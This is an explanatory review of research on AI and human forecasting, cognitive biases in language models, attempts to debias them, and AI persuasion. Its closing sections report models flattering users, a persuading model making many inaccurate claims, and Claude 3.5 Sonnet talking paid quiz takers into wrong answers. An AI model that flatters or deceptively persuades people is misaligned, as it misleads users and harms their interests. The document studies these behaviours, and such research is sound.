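AI systems have likely reached the level of the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI on those questions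 by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the newest systems. The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

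The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", answer the same new questions as the AI systems. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the Pros since 2024. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

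| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring. The two sides also seem to have had different strengths. Metaculus found that the Pros scored higher on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

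People may keep an advantage on less ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still think superforecasters are better than AI at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Both people and AI systems have been poor at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Alexander cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating how fast AI advances.

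Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held up so far, but narrowly. But superforecasters in the earlier tournament had less than half the error of untrained people, so an AI system at their level would probably beat most people easily.

No study seems to have split the gap between AI systems and people into bias, noise and information. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the method to AI systems only. They trained copies of one language model on thousands of news questions, using a different scoring rule for each copy. Two copies had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, but one had improved mainly by extracting more information, while the other had gained much more than the first from lower noise. Forecasters with similar scores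 can therefore make quite different errors, and this may be true of the bots and the Pros.

Such a study would also miss any bias that people and AI systems share. Comparing two forecasters who both expect too much change doesn't measure how much that bias reduces their accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) presents evidence that language models picked up human forecasters' biases from their training data.

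### When biases shrink and formulas fail

Some laboratory biases shrink when researchers present the problem more naturally. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems like this one. One percent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? Many people say about 80 percent, but the answer is about 8 percent.

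The problem is easier with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 95 also test positive, so 8 of the 103 positive results are correct. This format raised the share of people who reasoned correctly from 16 to 46 percent. Part of the error seen in laboratory studies therefore came from the original format, though more than half of participants still got the problem wrong.

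Paying people for correct answers helps less. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that test for anchoring and for neglect of base rates (how common something is in general). The students spent about 40 percent longer on the problems but did hardly any better. Competition may even add bias. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters sometimes cut their forecasts to zero when a surprise was still possible, and suspect that the forecasters were gambling to finish first.

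But a formula fitted to past cases can fail when conditions change. In 2020, for example, New York stopped allowing cash bail for most minor charges, so judges now make release decisions about a different mix of defendants from the one in Kleinberg's data. Someone would have to notice this and refit the algorithm.

An expert may also know something decisive that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. But people seem to be poor at recognising such cases, and to overrule formulas too often. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a test to choose among job applicants, and found that managers who more often overruled the test hired employees who left sooner.

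### Bias compared with noise and missing information

In the forecasting tournaments, which provide the best available estimate, noise explains about half of the gap between ordinary and excellent forecasters, bias in the narrow sense about a third, and information the rest. If overconfidence counted as a bias, bias might explain as much as noise does. The share also depends on the task. Making judgements consistent closed most of the gap in predicting grades but little of it in psychiatric diagnosis, where the main problem was the rule the clinicians followed.

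This matters for Sotala's proposal that an upload should edit out its biases, because noise is much easier to remove than bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. If ten forecasts have independent errors, averaging them cuts the variance due to noise to a tenth. An upload could average the judgements of ten copies of itself without anyone understanding how its brain works.

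The copies would need to differ, however. Ten copies that started from the same saved state and saw the same evidence in the same order might all give the same answer, which would be consistent but no more accurate than a single copy's. They would do better if each read the evidence in a different order or started from a state saved on a different day. Averaging their answers would still not remove the biases they all share with the original person.

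## Do machines reason without human biases?

Sotala suggested that a mind built from scratch might never have human biases. Language models are an imperfect test of this idea because they learn from human writing, but researchers can measure how biased they are with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people.

### How a bias test works

A bias test uses two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example for anchoring. In the control version, the model has to say what share of some resource it would allocate to a purpose. The treatment version starts with an extra question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" If the model's answers are higher on average in the treatment version, the 74% figure has probably raised them. The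 example comes from a set of 30,000 tests for 30 biases that Simon Malberg and colleagues built and many later researchers have used.

When the model chooses from a numbered scale of n options, a simple score is

score = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (n − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people usually show. On a scale of 11 options, averages of 5.0 and 6.6 give a score of 1.6/10, or 0.16. A score of −0.16 means that the irrelevant detail mattered just as much but pushed the answer the other way. Only a score near zero means that it made little difference.

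### Early results

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic psychology problems. One was the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found that some intuitive errors of earlier models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

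Results could also change between versions of the same product. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August. ChatGPT solved a version of the breast cancer problem in March but got it wrong in August, while Bard got it wrong in March and solved it in August. In March, both also switched treatment programmes when the question counted deaths instead of lives saved, as people do, but Bard no longer did so in August.

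### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If reasoning tokens work like deliberation, a model that writes more of them should be less biased. The early-stopping account of anchoring also predicts this, if the extra tokens act as extra steps away from the anchor.

Kraishan (2026) tested the prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The test used 30 of Malberg's scenarios, five for each of six biases. Kraishan compared each company's reasoning model with a counterpart that didn't reason, and limited reasoning to set amounts of up to 8,192 tokens. Each model answered each version of a scenario ten times at every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

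The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their scores were slightly further from zero in all four families, by an average of 0.031, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The size of the bias also didn't reliably fall as a model used more reasoning tokens. The table gives the average score for each bias.

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
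| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite in all seven, and reliably so |
| Loss aversion (minding losses more than equal gains) | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven, but not reliably |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing belief) | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven, but not reliably |
| Escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan) | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven, but not reliably |
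| Availability (judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.035 | Opposite in six of seven, and close to zero |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it was strong, with an average score 1.89 times the standard deviation of the individual scores (d = 1.89). "Not reliably" in the table means that five scenarios were too few to rule out chance. Loss aversion, for instance, had the largest average, but its scores varied widely between scenarios.

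The wording of the questions changed the models' answers, but not in the way framing changes people's. A test that counts only human-like shifts would make such a model look resistant to framing. The loss aversion result is harder to interpret, because a mind that cared only about the average payoff would also get negative scores on these questions. Those scores may therefore not be errors.

Kraishan suggests that companies may have trained their models so heavily to give rational answers that the models now overcorrect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found something similar with hindsight bias, which raises people's estimates of an outcome's probability once they know it happened. Jhang told models the outcome and asked them to estimate its probability as if they didn't know. On a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash's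 estimates were 1.9 percentage points lower than when it hadn't been told the outcome, and on a high setting they were 4.0 points lower. The instruction to disregard the outcome may have caused some of this, so overcorrection is only a plausible guess.

The models Kraishan tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026. The token limits on reasoning also didn't work as intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 went over the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of calls. Kraishan therefore counted the tokens each model actually used, but even the longest reasoning averaged only about 3,400 tokens per question, so the study can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

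Reasoning does help when there is something to calculate. In one of Jhang's experiments, four models estimated the overall success rate of two groups from either the groups' success rates or their failure rates. If 60 percent of people are in a group that succeeds half the time and the rest are in a group that succeeds 40 percent of the time, the answer is 46 percent under either wording. When the models answered directly, their estimates differed by an average of 9.2 points between the two wordings. The gap disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic first. Kraishan's scenarios are mostly managers' judgement calls with no formula, which may be why reasoning did so little there.

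### Does anchoring fade in better models?

Some researchers have found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave 100 questions to 11 models. One was how many fjords Norway has, after asking whether the number was higher or lower than 2,500. For questions of this kind, they used a standard measure from psychology:

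anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The two smallest models scored 0.50 and 0.62, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28. The smallest model showed clear anchoring on 60.5 percent of all questions, while a large Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering showed it on 22 percent.

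These comparisons don't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of model size and knowledge. A model that can recall how many fjords Norway has doesn't need the anchor. Huang, Bie and colleagues tried to choose questions that models couldn't answer from memory, but by late 2026 such questions were hard to find. Jhang reused some of their questions alongside new ones, and in a trial run GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the main anchoring tests for them. Kraishan's anchoring questions have no factual answers to recall, and on these the bias was as strong in reasoning models as in the others.

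Lou and Sun (2024) found in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* that even the stronger GPT models of the time consistently anchored on hints in their prompts. Asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, ignore the hint or reflect on their answers didn't solve this. However, some of the hints were presented as an expert's opinion, which anyone unsure of an answer has good reason to listen to.

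Jhang presented models with the same numbers, described either as the output of a random number generator or as figures from a reliable source. Numbers described as random had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They had a very large effect on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, whose index on a similar measure was about 0.95. The best models therefore seem fairly resistant to plainly irrelevant numbers, at least on factual questions.

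Jhang mainly tested whether it helps to ask a model for five weighted estimates and average them. The method cut Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Across 45 planned tests on several biases, only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. One possible reason is that the five estimates come from a single answer, so each can depend on the ones before it.

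### How a user's message changes the result

Most bias tests give the model a question with no conversation before it, which is not how people normally use these systems. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on nine biases in three conditions: with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a user message with biased reasoning.

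For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the bias (ignoring its direction) was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.401 after a biased one and 0.436 after a neutral one. Having any earlier message was enough to make the model more biased. Without the neutral condition, this increase would have looked like an effect of the user's bias. A neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku bias fell from 0.393 to 0.293.

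A user with a particular bias didn't tend to produce that same bias in the model. Flattery, where a model tells users what they want to hear, is a separate problem. A bias score describes a model in a particular setting, and an ordinary conversation can change that score by a quarter. All eight models date from 2024, but this warning about method applies to newer ones too.

### Where the biases come from

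A language model first learns to predict text, in a training stage called pretraining. In the next stage, instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses, and often from people's ratings of its answers.

Early evidence suggested that the biases came from the later stage of training, which uses instruction tuning and human feedback. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after that stage on tests that included the certainty effect. Offered a certain $3,000 or an 80 percent chance of $4,000, most people take the $3,000. If the probabilities are cut to 25 and 20 percent, many switch to the $4,000, although it is still 80 percent as likely as the $3,000. The score is how much the share of answers choosing the $3,000 rises when that option becomes certain. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, and a version with instruction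 tuning and human feedback scored 0.67.

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, trained each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The researchers found the same with Llama 2 and Mistral.

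The effect was modest. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models separate into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03. Still, the two studies are consistent if pretraining largely determines which biases a model is prone to and instruction tuning brings them out. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adds some support. In six small models, higher anchors mostly shifted the probabilities towards higher answers, and one of the six, GPT-2, had no instruction tuning.

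Human writing is a likely source of these biases, since pretraining consists mainly of predicting it. But none of these researchers compared a model trained on ordinary text with one trained on text free of human biases, which would be very hard to find. OLMo and T5 also differ in both internal design and training text. The evidence suggests that the biases come from pretraining, but it doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible.

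### Lacking human biases and lacking biases

A model can lack most human biases and still give answers that depend on irrelevant details. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, makes quick decisions and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41,500 responses from it. Jev appeared to do very well. It answered nine trick questions correctly every time, and in 2,000 responses it never chose to invest more in a bad project because of money already spent.

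Jev's results on the conjunction fallacy varied sharply between versions of the problem. Jev had to say whether it was more likely that a person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version of the problem. On an edited version, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more versions, and Jev got 54 percent of the responses wrong. It was always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. On two, its accuracy went from 0 to 100 percent when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

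Jev may have learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule behind it, although Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't prove that it memorised anything. The same doubt applies to any test that uses a textbook example.

Answer order also affected Jev's choice between removing a small risk completely and reducing the total harm by more. It chose the larger reduction in 99.6 percent of responses with one order and 65.6 percent with the other. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three older language models picked the first option on opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance. People are also sensitive to order, but familiar human shortcuts don't easily explain why a model would get one version of a problem wrong and a near-identical one right.

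Models still show less bias than people on some tests. In a study that Jhang cites, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of judgements, compared with 58.5 percent for people. An irrelevant roll of the dice also affected Jev much less than it affected people. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals who rolled a 9 recommended sentences about two and a half months longer than those who rolled a 3. For Jev, the difference was about nine days. But models may make errors where someone who knows only human psychology wouldn't look. A better check is to change many irrelevant details, including ones that don't affect people, and see whether the answer stays the same.

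### Trying to remove the biases

Sotala argued that a digital mind could edit out its biases. The simplest way to try to reduce a model's biases is to warn it about them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that warnings made answers far less dependent on the order of the options, but made anchoring and similar errors of judgement slightly worse. Kraishan had models restate every number in the question before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average fell only from about 0.163 to 0.148, a change small enough to be explained by chance.

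Further training has so far done little to reduce bias. Huang, Bie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of unbiased answers, and the share of questions on which it anchored fell only from 34.7 to 33.3 percent. A prompt that made the model set out a standard for its answer before answering reduced the share to 24.7 percent for Llama, but had no overall effect on a similar Qwen model.

A more direct test of Sotala's idea is to change a model's internal activity as it runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and the other discouraging it. For each model, they used the average difference between the two sets of recordings as a direction in its internal activity, and subtracted a multiple of that direction while the model worked on new questions.

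This method, called activation steering, reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama lost almost none of its general ability, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points across 25 other tests when the researchers targeted errors of judgement. It is doubtful that they had found the biases themselves, because pushing the model's activity in a random direction worked nearly as well, and a direction meant for one kind of bias worked about as well on another.

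Sotala is right that people can edit a digital mind, but nobody has yet shown that they can cleanly remove a bias from a language model. Better tools may change this. The failures so far support his warning that removing biases requires minds that are easy to understand as well as easy to modify.

Changing what the model reads is often an easier way to reduce bias. A program can ask the same question with the options in both orders and average the answers, which largely cancels a preference for the first option. Lou and Sun found that anchoring hints can also offset each other. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.0 without hints, 13.5 with one hint and 8.7 with another, but 10.1 with both.

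A program can also delete an irrelevant number before the model sees it, while a person who has watched the wheel of fortune stop at 65 can't choose to forget it. An upload could get the same benefit by restarting from a copy saved before it saw the wheel. Either way, someone first has to notice that the number is irrelevant. That is easy with a wheel of fortune but much harder with a house's asking price, because the price is partly relevant.

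## Social reasoning: self-serving beliefs and understanding other minds

People show the biases described so far even when they answer a questionnaire alone. Other errors may exist because people live among others. A false belief can help someone win allies, and people trying to predict a stranger may wrongly assume that the stranger thinks as they do.

### Beliefs that help people persuade

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A liar has to remember the truth while hiding any sign of nerves. Von Hippel and Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people who believe their own falsehoods avoid these signs because they aren't consciously lying. The psychologist Robert Kurzban adds that the mind has many specialised parts, which don't all need the same information. One part may work like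 a press secretary, who can defend an organisation more convincingly without knowing its secrets.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested Trivers's idea in *Deception and Self-Deception*. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and ranked them in groups of four. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they were in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a prize.

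Half the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 percent. The average was 57.8 percent among people who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0 percent among those who expected to persuade someone. Both groups were therefore overconfident, and expecting to persuade someone added about four points. This difference lost statistical significance if the researchers left out one person who had estimated 5 percent, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 percent.

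Trivers is right only if confidence also helps people persuade others. Before the interviews, the contestants received feedback that was correct only three quarters of the time, so chance made some more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then told the interviewers, in one sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. An extra point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after accounting for the number the contestant stated, so the way people spoke seems to have mattered too.

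When interviewers in some sessions first took a three-minute course in spotting lies, confidence no longer seemed to help. But very few contestants in those sessions happened to get misleading feedback, which makes the result hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Soldà and colleagues (2020) also found that people became more overconfident when they expected to persuade others, and more persuasive as a result.

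People can come to believe a position that someone else chose for them. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 people at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and give speakers 15 minutes to prepare. By the time the debate started, speakers were more likely to believe facts that helped their side and more confident that their side had the better case. The effect was about 21 percent as large as in laboratory studies, but an hour of hearing the other side's arguments didn't noticeably reduce it. A tenfold increase in the prize for accurate beliefs didn't reduce it by a statistically significant amount either.

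### Reasoning as a tool for argument

This was partly because debaters had put more effort into finding arguments for their own side. That fits Mercier and Sperber's view, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), that reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce and judge arguments. On this account, people look for evidence that supports their own view but are fairly good at judging other people's arguments, so confirmation bias does less harm in a group, where each member makes the case for one view and the others look for its flaws.

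Their best evidence comes from a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. To check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", someone must turn over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10 percent of people get this right alone, but in one set of experiments 80 percent did when they worked in groups.

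Copying a member who knows the answer explains only part of the improvement. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group of five has about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one such person. Many groups must therefore have found the answer through discussion even though no member knew it at the start, and Mercier and Sperber cite research in which this happened.

Discussion helps less when nobody can prove who is right, as in most political debates. It can make opinions more extreme if everyone already agrees. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people later used it for reflection and planning too.

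If Mercier and Sperber are right, a digital mind could benefit from arguing with others, but copies of the same mind might agree too readily. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues found that language models did better at arithmetic when several copies read and criticised one another's answers. Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the gain from such debates came from taking a majority vote.

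### Models that agree with their users

A language model doesn't need allies, but its training can create a similar pressure. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues measured this in 11 models, using posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one test, the researchers described the same conflict to a model from each side. In 48 percent of cases, the model told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong.

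In a second study that year, Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more, so training on users' ratings could keep models flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

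Such flattery differs from Trivers's self-deception, in which a person's private belief changes. A flattering model may still answer accurately when the user doesn't reveal an opinion. A program could therefore remove the user's opinion from the question, just as it could remove an irrelevant number, or describe the dispute without saying which side the user is on. There is no equally simple way to correct the bias of a debater who has spent 15 minutes preparing one side.

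### Giving human limits to other minds

Sotala's claim that people treat every mind as if it were human rests partly on an experiment in Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996). Nearly all the students in it agreed on a questionnaire that God can do many things at once. They also heard short stories. In one, a trapped boy starts to pray while God is answering a prayer elsewhere, and "before long" God moves a rock to free the boy. The students then had to say whether the story had included certain statements, such as that God had just finished answering another prayer.

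Students in Barrett and Keil's study often remembered stories about God as saying that he had human limits, when the stories hadn't said so. They were right about 86.2 percent of the plain facts in the stories but only 38.8 percent of the statements that gave God human limits. To test whether the wording of the stories encouraged these mistakes, Barrett and Keil told another group the same stories about an imaginary supercomputer called Uncomp. These students first learned that Uncomp covers the whole Earth, never moves and does many things at once, and they passed a quiz on this. They were right about 81.5 percent of the plain facts but only 49.1 percent of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits.

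Some students even remembered Uncomp moving. The wording of the stories may explain part of this, but the result supports Sotala's idea that people can know a mind is unlike theirs and still imagine it as human. Reminding people of what they know may help a little. Students who first answered questions about God's abilities scored 47.3 percent on the statements about God, while the others scored 38.8 percent.

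### How well models predict people

Sotala predicted that a built system might at first misjudge people. This seems less likely for language models, because they learn from human writing. The largest test so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments.

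Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64 percent), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56 percent) and specialised psychological models 0.56 (about 57 percent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

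Llama's score matters more for Sotala's prediction because, without any special training, Llama was already almost as good as models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It was helped by having access to each person's earlier choices, and its training text may have included descriptions of some of the experiments.

Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training, such as a game with three options instead of two. It did less well on logic questions based on the American law school admission test, where it scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92 (lower is better). If the questions had that test's usual five options, assigning each option an equal probability would have scored 1.61, which is better than both models.

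Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. It still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when given a false instruction to always choose J, and on two tasks even when given only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

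The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur's input showed that the participant had been choosing other options, so a good predictor of that person should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also predicted best with the original text intact. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the criticism does "shift the burden of proof" but doesn't refute the wider research programme.

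Centaur has a more serious problem when it has to behave like a person for a whole experiment, instead of predicting one choice at a time. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often than another for 50 rounds, and then the two swap. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, because people rarely switch. But if that model plays the game itself, it may never switch machines.

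Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur sometimes did this. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce that pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same game. The two findings are compatible because a player can earn a typical total without exploring the way people do.

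*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) accepts that the Centaur model can predict people's behaviour in experiments, but denies that this makes it a general theory of the mind. Its predictions may be enough to anticipate a customer's next choice, but it is much less reliable at predicting how people will behave over many steps, which someone planning a new policy needs to know.

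### How well people predict models

People seem to predict other people better than they predict machines. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues used, players of economic games predicted a person's choices more accurately than an artificial agent's. Centaur showed the same gap, predicting people correctly 64 percent of the time and artificial agents 35 percent.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan told participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked them to predict whether the same person or model would get a related question right. Across nearly 19,000 judgements on 79 kinds of task, participants were fairly good at predicting this for people but much worse for models. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. Anyone who can explain calculus can almost certainly count the letters in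 a word, but language models have often failed at counting letters.

Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are costly, a more capable model can do worse than a simpler one on the questions people choose to give it, because people trust it with the wrong ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. People may get better at judging models with experience, but each new model can fail on different questions, much as Sotala warned.

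### Why models can be persuasive

A mind that predicts people well might also learn to exploit their biases. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were on political issues, in three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again.

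Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. Some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, which suggests they persuaded people mainly by giving them more information.

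Much of this information was false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. People may have treated a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which is reasonable only if most of the claims are true. Mercier and Sperber give evidence that people judge arguments well, but that skill helps little here, because someone can follow an argument perfectly and still have no quick way to check its facts.

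A different experiment more closely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human. When the persuader argued for the right answer, they chose it 89 percent of the time with Claude and 85 percent with a human.

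Claude was therefore better at talking people into answers that lost them money. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, but they weren't trained negotiators or salespeople, so the experiment doesn't quite refute the prediction. The stakes were also small, and people might resist more if they stood to lose their savings. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and models from late 2026 are far more capable.
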